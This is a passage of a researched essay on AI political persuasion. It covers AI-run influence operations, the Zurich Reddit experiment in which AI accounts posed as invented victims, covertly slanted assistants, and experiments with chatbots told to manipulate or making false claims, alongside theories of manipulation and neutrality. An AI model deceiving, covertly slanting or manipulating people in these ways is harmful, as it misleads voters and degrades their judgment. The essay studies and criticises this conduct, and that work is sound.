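Foreign governments can use the same method. In late October 2026, a video clip showed a supposed former student accusing James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual misconduct. AFP found that the clip was probably AI-altered and that the accusation had the typical features of a Russian disinformation campaign. When NewsGuard, a company that monitors disinformation, asked Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot about the accusation, all three repeated it. When AFP asked the same tools after fact-checkers had widely debunked the accusation, they cited the fact-checkers.

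How often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda is disputed. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of its tests. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a 2025 article in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, found false claims in only 5% of the answers it analyzed. The chatbots cited Pravda sites mainly when reliable sources hadn't covered the subject. NewsGuard chose false claims that the network was already spreading, so its figure is better evidence of what a determined operator can get chatbots to repeat than of what ordinary users see.

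Developers' threat reports are the main source of information on AI-run fake accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 social media accounts for several clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should like, share or reply. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes an operation, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts and replies to them, to make the posts look popular.

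These reports are good evidence that such operations exist and of how they work, but poor evidence of how many there are, because a developer can report only operations that use its own models and that it detects. Olejnik expects careful operators to run downloadable models on their own computers to avoid detection by developers. As of January 2026, he knew of no state agency or platform that systematically identified large AI-driven influence operations.

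Independent researchers have sometimes managed to study an operation from outside. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined a Russian-backed site that posed as an American news outlet. The site began to use OpenAI's models in 2023, which helped it publish more articles on a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. However, the researchers showed these readers the articles, and could not tell how many of the site's real visitors changed their minds.

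Counts of accounts or posts are even weaker evidence that anyone changed their mind. A thousand posts may have no human readers, and their likes may come from other fake accounts. Any people who read them may already agree. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) examined Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, using a survey of about 1,500 American users and data on which accounts they followed. Just 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and most of the exposure was among strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The campaign used people instead of language models, and the study might have missed small effects, but it shows that a large number of posts can have little effect on opinion.

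### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people mark replies that changed their view, without the forum members' knowledge. The accounts claimed identities that suited their arguments, including a male rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

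The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. Generic replies used only the post itself. Personalized replies also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model guessed from what the poster had written before. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had changed people's minds on the forum.

The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) claimed that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. Posters marked 18% of the personalized replies as having changed their view, 17% of the generic ones and 9% of those from the specially trained model, compared with 3% of ordinary users' replies.

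The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds, because the experiment randomized only which kind of AI reply a post received. The human figure includes low-effort replies, and users chose which posts to answer. The AI accounts could also invent relevant life stories, so some of their success may be due to lying. The comparison between personalized and generic AI replies was randomized, and the 1-point gap fits the survey experiments in which personal data added very little.

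The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and they made it public in April 2025. Their rules prohibit undisclosed AI comments. No user had agreed to take part, but the researchers had told the model in its prompt that users had given informed consent. People who come to the forum to discuss abuse or racism had been replying to invented victims. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level."

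The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, that disclosure would have made the test unrealistic, and that the public needs to know how persuasive AI can be. But the university's ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, and they did neither. They could have learned much of what they did from volunteers on a copy of the forum. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

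### Assistants with a slant

The Zurich accounts were trying to change people's minds. Researchers have had to go back to paid participants to test whether a slanted assistant can also change minds while appearing only to help.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher, Feng and colleagues recruited 299 Democrats and Republicans. One group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to answer like a liberal, another used one instructed to answer like a conservative, and a third used one without such an instruction. In one task, participants used the chatbot to learn about obscure political topics and then gave their opinions on them. In another, they acted as a mayor and divided a budget between services such as education and public safety. In both tasks, people moved towards the chatbot's side, even when they belonged to the other party. Those who knew more about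 AI moved slightly less. The effect may be smaller on familiar questions.

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 935 registered American voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with one of three ordinary models. The models had favoured Biden in the researchers' tests, but the researchers added no slant and did not tell them to persuade. After five exchanges, about 20% of Trump's supporters backed him less strongly. The study only compared support before and after the conversations, so the 20% probably overstates the effect.

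Writing tools can have a similar influence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested sentences in favour, some had one that suggested sentences against, and a control group wrote without help. People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side. A survey afterwards found that their own opinions had moved the same way.

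Writers might have accepted suggestions to save effort and then given survey answers that matched what they had written. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested some other explanations in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, using two experiments with 2,582 people. Suggestions that appeared while people typed moved their attitudes more than the same kind of arguments shown as fixed text, so reading the arguments does not explain the whole effect. Most participants did not notice the bias. Warning them about it, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

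All of these tools were more slanted than a normal product is likely to be, except in the study by Potter and colleagues. Ordinary use can also leave people better informed. In randomised trials with 2,858 people, Luettgau and colleagues found that researching political topics with AI improved the accuracy of people's beliefs as much as searching the internet did. More accurate beliefs may lead people to change sides.

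### The missing measurement

The audits of real products did not measure opinions. The experiments did, but mostly with artificial assistants. Nobody has published a study that randomly varies what a popular assistant tells its real users about politics and then measures their views.

A developer could run a randomized experiment on real users fairly easily. When a user who has agreed to take part first asks about an election, the software would randomly assign them to one of two versions of the assistant. A survey would ask for their opinions a few days later and again near polling day. Assigning users when they first ask about the election greatly reduces the number of people needed. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 1,570 people per group, as calculated in the section on experiments. If about half of adults use chatbots and 8% of all adults ask one about the election, only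 around one chatbot user in six would see a difference between the versions. If the study assigned all chatbot users instead, the average difference would fall to about 0.3 points, and it would need more than 60,000 people per group.

Developers could compare versions of an assistant that they would be willing to release anyway, such as one with memory and one without, or an old model and its replacement. This would avoid giving voters deliberately slanted answers, which would be hard to defend even with consent. Participants would know that their assistant might differ from other people's, but not how. Companies routinely run tests like this to see which version users prefer, so they would mainly need to add consent and a survey about politics.

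Meta set a precedent for letting outsiders run experiments on a company's users around the 2020 US election, when it let academics randomly change the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) found that switching people from the usual feed to a chronological one considerably changed what they saw, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes over three months. However, the academics depended on Meta for access, and an AI developer might refuse a study that could embarrass it.

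Researchers can run a smaller version without the company. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 volunteers on X. After the volunteers had seen either more or less hostile political content for ten days, their feelings towards the other party had shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The Princeton team's extension already switches ChatGPT's memory on and off. If the team left the setting in place for a month and then asked users about the candidates, it could measure an effect on their views, but it would need far more than 160 users.

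## When persuasion becomes manipulation or coercion

Two chatbots could each move voters by 13 points, one with sound arguments and the other with threats. The standard of non-coercion allows only the arguments, because it requires influence to leave people able to judge and to refuse. Threats are easy to rule out, but the standard is much harder to apply to a long, polite conversation full of facts, which is how AI seems to persuade best.

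### Coercion

Robert Nozick's *Coercion* (1969) analyses coercion mainly in terms of threats. One person threatens another by making it credible that he will leave her worse off if she refuses his demand, and coerces her if she gives in at least partly for that reason. An offer would leave her better off if she accepted. Nozick measured "worse" and "better" against what would normally happen or what morally ought to happen, and where these differ he suggested using whichever she would prefer. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define coercion as constraining someone's choices until the only rational course is the one the coercer wants.

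In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) described coercion by AI as still largely hypothetical. They were writing about systems that produce text, rather than software that also runs accounts or controls access to a service.

Suppose 400 accounts run by one program tell the woman collecting signatures against the bus lane that they will post bad reviews of her shop until she withdraws the petition. That is a threat by Nozick's definition. People could do the same by hand, but few campaigns could afford to hire 400 people for a dispute about parking. If the accounts only insult her and demand nothing, they have not made this kind of threat, though she may well stop campaigning. The abuse might still count as coercion under the definition based on options, if it leaves silence as her only reasonable choice.

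A government could also make people listen to its case before they can use a service they need. Imagine that tenants can claim housing benefit only through a chatbot that defends the government's rent policy for five minutes before it opens the form. This condition is a threat because tenants are entitled to the benefit, and withholding it would leave them worse off than they ought to be. A free music app that plays political advertisements is only making an offer, because nobody is entitled to free music. The moral comparison matters here because, if the benefits office had done this for years, comparing the condition only with what normally happens would reveal nothing wrong.

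Coercion doesn't make anyone agree in either example. The shopkeeper still opposes the bus lane, and a tenant can sit through the five minutes without being persuaded. Coercion affects public opinion less directly, by silencing people their neighbours would otherwise have heard or by exposing more people to one side's arguments.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Manipulation is harder to define, and the same chatbot can be manipulative under one of the main accounts but not under another. Suppose a campaign for a rent cap runs a page headed "Ask the Yes campaign". Its chatbot tells each voter at the start that it is software and supports the cap. In a 14-minute conversation it makes 37 factual claims, which is typical of the AI persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2026. Unlike this campaign, the researchers did not tell people whether they were talking to an AI. At the average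 inaccuracy rate in the 2025 experiments, 16%, about six of the chatbot's claims would be false.

One account defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. The clearest example would be a subliminal advertisement that made people thirsty without their noticing, if such advertisements worked as well as people imagine. The chatbot doesn't bypass reasoning in this way, since the voter reads its claims and can dispute them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such a strict definition would also exclude guilt trips and nagging. A definition that covered every non-rational influence would be too broad, because it would count dressing up for a job interview as manipulation.

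Massimo Renzo takes a middle position, arguing that manipulators use people's ability to reason but deliberately interfere with it so that people respond badly to the reasons they have. On this view, whether the chatbot manipulates the voter depends on why 37 claims persuade better than five, which nobody knows. If each claim persuades on its merits, the voter is responding to reasons. If she takes a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its claims, and the campaign is counting on that, the chatbot is manipulating her.

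Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, emotions or attention go wrong, for example by inducing a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the trickery account as the most influential one and credits it with avoiding counterexamples that seriously undermined its rivals, but ultimately rejects it.

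The six false claims look like trickery, but it is unclear who did the tricking. In Noggle's version, the influencer must regard the belief they are inducing as faulty. The campaign may never have seen the false claims, because the model composed them during the conversation, and it is hard to say whether a language model regards anything as false. Jason Hanna and others require only that the belief be faulty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The six claims meet that condition whatever the campaign knew.

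Michael Klenk thinks manipulation is a kind of negligence, in which someone uses a method of influence without caring whether it shows people good reasons. His account doesn't depend on what the manipulator knows. It fits a campaign that tells its chatbot to give as many facts as possible, tracks how many people it converts, and never checks the facts. Keith Dowding has a stricter test for democratic debate, which rules out appeals to reasons that the persuader does not accept. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots argued against whatever each participant believed, and they could hardly pass this test. A barrister or a competitive debater could hardly pass it either, so it is probably too strict for campaigns.

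On the pressure account, a manipulator makes refusal unpleasant but stops short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who takes a drug mainly because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. The campaign chatbot can't pressure the voter this way, because the voter can close the page without consequence. Pressure is more of a concern with a companion chatbot whose user fears losing its affection, or a campaign bot that texts someone every evening until she agrees. Most supporters of this account claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation, so a chatbot that applies none could still be manipulative in another way.

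Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. An openly partisan chatbot is less likely to count as manipulative under this definition, because people who know that someone is trying to influence them can take that into account. Deception still counts, since planting a false belief is a way of influencing someone covertly. The effect of the number of claims may also be hidden, because the voter can see from the page which side the chatbot is on, but not that 37 claims usually persuade people more than 12 do.

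This account has difficulty explaining nagging and peer pressure, because the victim can see exactly what is going on. Susser and colleagues reply that in such cases the manipulator has probably tried to conceal the strategy and failed. That is hard to believe of the encyclopedia's example, a teenager who nags for a new phone.

The verdict on the Yes campaign's chatbot also depends on what the campaign knows about the false claims.

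| Account | The campaign knows that six claims are false | Nobody has checked the claims | All 37 claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, strictly defined | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Interfering with reason (Renzo) | Manipulation | Probably not, without intent | Depends on why quantity persuades |
| Trickery, judged by the influencer's beliefs (Noggle, 1996) | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Only if the campaign means to mislead |
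| Trickery, judged by the facts (Hanna) | Manipulation | Manipulation | Only if the overall picture is misleading |
| Negligence (Klenk) | Manipulation | Manipulation | Only if the campaign did not care |
| Pressure | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Manipulation | Probably not, without intent | Only if it exploits an effect that voters don't notice |

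### Why dense, mostly true information is the hard case

Most of what these chatbots tell people is accurate, so the right-hand column is the closest to their ordinary practice, but it is also where the accounts' conclusions are least certain. Giving someone true and relevant information is normally the model of respectful persuasion, provided they can scrutinise it.

The conversation about the rent cap leaves the voter little time to scrutinize the AI's claims. The AI averaged 294 words per message in the 2026 experiments, so six turns come to about 1,760 words. Reading them takes more than seven minutes at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. She has less than seven minutes left to type her replies and think, or about 11 seconds per claim.

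A book also contains more claims than most readers will check, but people don't call it manipulative for being long. The reader can stop reading, just as the voter can close the page. But a book cannot respond to a reader's doubts, whereas the chatbot meets each of the voter's objections with more facts, so she may never have both an unanswered doubt and time to look into it. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly worry that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to tell which ones matter most. However, the AI's effect lasted at least as well as that of human persuaders, which is some evidence that people were not simply overwhelmed.

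True claims can also mislead through selection. Suppose a rent cap lowers rents for people who already have a flat and makes flats harder to find for everyone else. A chatbot could spend a whole conversation on the lower rents without saying anything false. If it is labelled "Ask the Yes campaign", voters can make allowances, because they expect a campaign to be selective. The same claims from an "independent voter guide" would be much harder to defend, since voters would have no reason to suspect that it had left out the drawbacks.

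A message packed with true information from an openly partisan source therefore seems acceptable on most of these accounts. The main doubt is whether people evaluate the claims or only react to how many there are. An experiment could settle this by varying the number of weak claims while keeping the strong ones the same.

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from how the influence works, as when someone deceives a voter or exploits her fears, and it occurs whether or not the attempt succeeds. Outcome harm comes from what the person then believes or does, and even honest persuasion can cause it. In their example, someone follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal, without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

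A chatbot could therefore wrong many voters without changing an election result, or help pass a disastrous law without wronging anyone it talked to. In politics, judging the process is usually more practical than judging the outcome. Everyone can agree that losing one's savings to fraud is bad, but the two sides in a referendum disagree about which result would be harmful. The EU's ban on manipulative techniques requires actual or likely significant harm, so it is easier to apply to fraud than to a referendum.

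El-Sayed and colleagues also define manipulation by a system's output, not anyone's intentions. An output is manipulative if it is likely to change what people think or do by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. This definition suits language models, whose intentions are hard to determine. Under it, the six false claims about the rent cap could be manipulative even if the campaign had acted in good faith.

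Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The encyclopedia gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Most would say the lives he saves outweigh the wrong, though it would still have been better to get the answer honestly. Campaigns rarely have a justification as strong as saving lives.

Scholars disagree more about what the process harm consists of. Susser and colleagues argue that the deeper harm is to autonomy, because people who don't understand what is influencing them act for reasons they can't recognise. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests could show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. The accounts of manipulation suggest several things such tests could measure.

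### Counting manipulative moves

The most direct method is to search transcripts for manipulative moves. Google DeepMind published its first results on harmful manipulation in 2025, with its model Gemini 3 Pro. In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues described the methods in more detail and added counts of manipulative moves. Their nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

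The 3,603 people in the policy experiments first rated a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups. One group read six cards that argued for one side. Another exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side and an instruction not to deceive. The third talked to the same model, which was instructed to use particular manipulative techniques. Everyone then rated the proposal again. They could also sign a petition and donate some of a small bonus to a campaign group, not knowing that the researchers had invented it.

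Another language model searched the conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, vilifying an out-group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, making people doubt their sources of information, and making them doubt their own perception.

| Public policy experiments | Cards | Chatbot with a goal only | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one manipulative move | – | 8.8% | 30.3% |
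| Opponents who changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Neutral people and supporters whose view became much stronger | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| People who signed a petition for the side they had heard | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| People who donated to that side | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The chatbot told to manipulate made manipulative moves more than three times as often as the one that wasn't, but their results were almost the same, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Both chatbots changed more minds than the cards did, although the difference in donations might have been due to chance. Indian participants were more likely to sign and donate than participants in other countries, even though their existing views strengthened less often.

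Some manipulative tactics may make a chatbot less persuasive. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, while those that vilified a group or cast doubt on people's sources were more likely to do so. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting. In the health experiments, however, instructions to manipulate increased the model's influence. Among people who initially preferred the invented food supplement that the model wasn't promoting, 55% switched to the other one when the model had those instructions, compared with 41% when it had only the goal and 46% of those who read cards instead. The number of manipulative tactics is therefore a poor guide to how many people a chatbot will influence, though it may still be a good measure of process harm.

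The count would also miss what is troubling about the Yes campaign's chatbot. A transcript with 37 claims, six of them false, could score zero because the list of eight moves doesn't include factual errors or the number of claims. Some of the moves are hard to identify without checking facts. A warning that a policy will cause deaths could be fearmongering or useful information, depending on whether it is exaggerated or true. Akbulut and colleagues tested their judging model against human annotations, but only for conversations about policy.

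Tests with simulated participants overstate how often models manipulate real people. When a language model also played the participant, 64.5% of replies contained a manipulative move with instructions to manipulate, and 22.3% did without them. Both rates were more than double those in conversations with people.

### What people notice and what they believe

People are bad at noticing false claims on their own. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between inaccurate claims and suspicions of lying, which means inaccuracy can account for only 0.25% of the variation in suspicion (0.05 squared).

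The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because the automated fact-checker's mistakes weaken any correlation and someone who suspects an honest error may not want to call it a lie. But the measured correlation is so low that voters' suspicions probably offer them very little protection.

The Google DeepMind experiments had similar results. Participants in the policy experiments rated whether the chatbot had given them a balanced and objective perspective. The chatbot instructed to manipulate scored 3.5 out of 5, and the one without those instructions scored 3.7, although both argued for one side. Participants could not look anything up because the researchers did not let them leave the browser window. Voters outside an experiment can check what a chatbot tells them, but many won't.

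People cannot reliably report that a chatbot has misled them, so researchers would have to test what they believe. They could give people a list of statements some days after the conversation, ask which are true, and compare the scores with a control group's. The scoring would need to account for how much each belief matters. If the voter believed everything the Yes chatbot told her, she would have up to 31 new true beliefs and six false ones, which a simple count would score as a large improvement. But a single false belief about what would happen to her own rent could matter more than a dozen true ones about other cities.

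A better test would give more weight to the facts that matter most to the decision and include facts that favour the No side. It could then detect persuasion that uses only selected truths, because someone who had heard only those truths would do well on half of the questions and no better than the control group on the other half.

The comparison should also include what the voter would otherwise have heard. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. They point out that much ordinary political advocacy is also selective or misleading, so a chatbot that makes six false claims might still be better than a leaflet.

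### Telling people how it was done

Someone who changed her mind for good reasons should be willing to keep her new view after learning how she came to it. Susser and colleagues write that people who discover they were manipulated feel "played". Researchers could measure this by telling a random half of the participants, after the usual second rating, what the chatbot's instructions were, which of its claims were false and what it had left out, and then asking everyone for a third rating. If the persuasive effect fell from 10 points to 4 among those who were told and stayed at 10 among the rest, about 6 of the 10 points had depended on something participants did not know.

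Akbulut and colleagues already had most of what such a test needs. At the end of their experiments, participants learned what had really happened through a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. But participants gave their final ratings before this debriefing, so the ratings cannot show which changes of mind would have survived it.

The results would be hard to interpret whether people kept the view or abandoned it. People can keep a view because they endorse it or because they cannot get rid of it. In the writing-assistant experiments by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, warning people about the bias after they had written did not reduce the shift in their opinions. It would be strange to conclude from this that the influence was legitimate. Other people might abandon a well-supported view because they resent being tricked. Researchers could partly separate these reactions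 by correcting the false claims for one group and revealing only the hidden instructions to another.

### When acceptable conversations add up

Suppose a company's assistant passes all of these tests. It is open about which side it favours, its claims are true, and its users keep their new views after reading the instructions it was given. If it also talks to a large part of the electorate, the company could decide a close referendum without manipulating or coercing anyone.

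Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could become concentrated in the hands of developers and whoever can afford the most capable systems. The objection is that no private company should have that much power over public decisions when voters cannot remove it, even if it uses the power honestly. Users' consent to their own conversations does not answer this objection, because nobody agreed to the combined influence of all those conversations, which also affects people who have never used the assistant.

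Newspapers and broadcasters have long had influence of this kind, and democracies have tolerated it. The comparison seems fair on size, at least for now. In the hypothetical referendum from the section on whole electorates, an assistant that a tenth of voters consulted produced a net shift of 0.2 points. A newspaper read by a tenth of voters would have the same effect if it moved its readers as far. People would call that newspaper powerful, but few would want to close it.

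However, the comparison does not show that such power is harmless. Many democracies limit how many newspapers or television stations one owner can have, and some require broadcasters to be impartial. These rules apply to honest owners too. Opponents can also answer a newspaper more easily than a private conversation. Many readers know a paper's politics when they buy it, but people may have chosen an assistant for unrelated reasons, such as how well it writes emails.

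AI could also spread influence more widely. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion might help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. They add that platforms still control who can contact their users, and that people might learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-generated. So far, the evidence that they will is weak, since labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive.

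The concentration argument seems a good reason to watch the largest assistants closely, but it is not yet evidence that any of them has too much influence. An assistant could also meet the non-coercion standard and still cause this harm, because the standard applies to each conversation separately. To answer the argument, a company would have to show that its assistant is neutral, meaning that its conversations taken together do not favour one side.

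## What neutrality between viewpoints requires

Neutrality between viewpoints can mean several things. A town clerk who answers residents' questions about a bus lane, for example, could give supporters and opponents equally good answers, agree to help either side with a leaflet, or keep her own opinion to herself. She could also run a public meeting by rules that both sides accept, or try to make her answers persuade equal numbers of people to each side. An AI system can meet some of these standards and fail others, so a claim that it is neutral means little unless the people making it say which standard they tested.

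| Version of neutrality | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Mirrored requests get equally good answers | Send pairs of requests that differ only in the side they take, and compare the answers |
| Equal willingness | The system will argue for either side if a user asks | Request one-sided texts in both directions, and count refusals and texts that argue something else |
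| Equal effect | The system is as persuasive for one side as for the other | Randomly assign people to chatbots that argue for each side, and compare the persuasive effects |
| Declining to take sides | The system states no position of its own | Ask neutrally worded questions many times and look for a consistent stance |
| Fair process | People form their views under conditions that both sides could accept | Compare the conversation with a procedure that has those conditions |

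A chatbot that agrees to write a speech for each side shows equal willingness, but it fails to treat the sides equally if it writes one of the speeches badly. Equal treatment also covers ordinary questions, where nobody has asked for an argument. The Princeton team ran a variant of this test by comparing ChatGPT's answers to the same question with memory on and off, which changed the information it had about the user.

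A system that refuses every political request would pass three of the five tests: it treats both sides alike, is equally unwilling to argue for either, and never takes a position. But it would be no help to voters. Refusing only one side's requests is worse. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* points out that such refusals can make a system biased overall, even though a refusal is a safe answer to any single request.

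### Equal effect as a difference between two effects

The test of equal effect compares two persuasive effects, each with its own control group:

*gap = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)*

Here A₁ is the average support for candidate A among people who talked to a chatbot that argued for A, and A₀ is the average among similar people in a control group. B₁ and B₀ are the same quantities for candidate B. A gap of zero means the chatbots were equally persuasive.

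In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. The difference was 2.39 points in Harris's favour.

A gap is harder to measure than a single effect because it combines the sampling errors of four groups. On the assumptions used in the section on experiments, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 3,140 people in each group, or roughly 12,500 in all. That is four times the total needed to detect a 2-point difference between two chatbots. A smaller study that finds no significant gap has not shown that the effects are equal.

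The 2.39-point difference could reflect who the two chatbots were talking to rather than a bias towards Harris, because each spoke to a different group of voters. Suppose both argued equally well, and each moved wavering voters by 15 points and nobody else. If 26% of likely Trump voters and 10% of likely Harris voters were wavering, the effects would be 3.9 and 1.5 points, which is almost exactly the published result.

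The audience's initial opinion matters even when both chatbots talk to the same people, because an audience that rates a policy at 80 out of 100 has far more room to move down than up. One side may also have better arguments on the subjects that come up.

Researchers could better judge whether a model argues equally hard for both candidates by having the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots talk to the same undecided voters and comparing the transcripts. If the model made 30 claims per conversation for Harris and 15 for Trump, it was probably arguing harder for Harris regardless of the audience.

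### Equal treatment against equal effect

To close the gap between the Harris and Trump chatbots, a developer would have to make the Harris chatbot about 61% less persuasive, for example by letting it use fewer facts. If the audiences had caused the whole gap, equalizing the effects this way would mean giving people who asked for the case for Harris a deliberately worse answer than people who asked for the case for Trump. The size of the reduction would also have to change whenever the number of wavering voters did.

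Equal treatment seems the better rule for developers, because they control their system's answers but not its audience. Political philosophers had already reached a similar view about governments. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and argued that nobody could achieve all three. He thought neutrality of effect was "undoubtedly impossible", because institutions such as schools inevitably sway the society around them. A difference in effects is still worth investigating, because it may be the first sign that a model argues better for one side.

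### Can anything be fully neutral?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* argues that no version of neutrality is fully achievable. There is no neutral point between left and right, because moderation is a political position too. Saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the commitment to neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. Neutrality is also hard to verify, since nobody can be certain of a decision-maker's intentions or of all the consequences of a decision.

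Language models' answers reflect the biases of their training data and raters. They also vary at random, so a model that is balanced on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

The paper's solution comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". The paper proposes eight ways to approximate neutrality. The table applies them to a resident's question about whether the town should build the bus lane.

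| Approach | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | The resident learns nothing |
| Avoidance | It explains what a bus lane is | The reply may confuse or frustrate her |
| Reasonable pluralism | It sets out every reasonable view | Long answers, and someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | It gives a slanted answer and labels the slant | The answer can still influence her |
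| Uniform neutrality | It gives drivers and bus passengers the same answer | It cannot tailor the answer to her needs |
| Reflective neutrality | It adopts each user's own leaning | It may reinforce what people already think |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's known biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Assistants with different leanings compete | Users may get contradictory answers |

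Reflective neutrality is neutral only in a loose sense, since an assistant that agrees with everyone can drive the two sides apart. Neutrality through diversity requires the available assistants to lean in different directions, but according to the paper, most models at the time leaned left.

The argument that neutrality is impossible is convincing, but it mostly shows that nobody can be neutral by every standard at once. A developer can still check whether this month's model refuses more requests from one side than last month's did. The paper itself mentions a narrower kind of neutrality that may be achievable, which requires only that the justification for a rule not assume that one way of life is better than another.

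### False balance

Reasonable pluralism can go wrong when one side's claims are much weaker. Someone who asks whether slavery is wrong, for example, does not need to hear both sides. The same paper tested several models on 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that, by its standard, called for a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, set out several viewpoints in 69% of its answers and avoided the question in another 17%.

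The problem is harder in ordinary politics. The models in the election study by Lin and colleagues made more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates in all three countries, so one candidate's record can't explain the whole pattern. The models may have learned from text in which arguments for the right contained more errors, or they may have been worse at finding accurate arguments for that side. The fact-checking could also have been stricter with claims for the right, but to explain the pattern it would need a similar bias in all three countries.

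If a developer requires equally long and confident cases for both sides, the model may fill one of them with false claims. If the developer requires accuracy instead, the cases may be unequal. Suppose a chatbot makes 20 claims for each candidate, of which two are false for one and six for the other. Removing the false claims leaves 18 and 14. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that persuasion was 0.3 points higher per extra claim. If the claims themselves are what persuades people, having four fewer claims might make the second candidate's case about 1.2 points less persuasive.

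That drawback seems acceptable. Holding both sides to the same standard of accuracy is one way to treat them equally, while allowing one side more errors gives it an advantage by misleading voters. But the standard only settles questions of fact. Traffic counts can show whether a bus lane shortens journeys, but not whether shorter journeys are worth the lost parking spaces. A model is not neutral if it presents the evidence as settling that second question.

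### Measuring slant

Early tests gave language models multiple-choice questionnaires, such as the Political Compass, and used the answers to place the models on a left-right scale. Few people use a chatbot that way. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) instead built *IssueBench* from requests that real users had sent. They extracted 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", and 212 political issues. They worded each issue in a neutral, a positive and a negative way, which gives about 2.49 million possible prompts. Another model then classified each response on a scale from "only pro" to "only con".

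The study tested eight models from late 2024 on a sample of these prompts. With neutral wording, each model had a usual stance on at least 70% of the issues, meaning that at least half of its texts on the issue took that stance. GPT-4o-mini had a usual stance on 180 of the 212 issues, and it was for or against on 111 of them. Some of this is harmless, because 25 issues concern crimes such as domestic violence or ideologies such as fascism. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote consistently in favour of gender-inclusive language, an issue that divides Americans.

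The positive and negative wordings tested whether models were equally willing to argue either side of an issue. GPT-4o-mini consistently argued for an issue on request in 167 cases and against it in 197. The more positively a model wrote about an issue by default, the harder it was to make it argue against that issue. A model's default stance can therefore also weaken the texts it writes for users who ask for the opposite stance.

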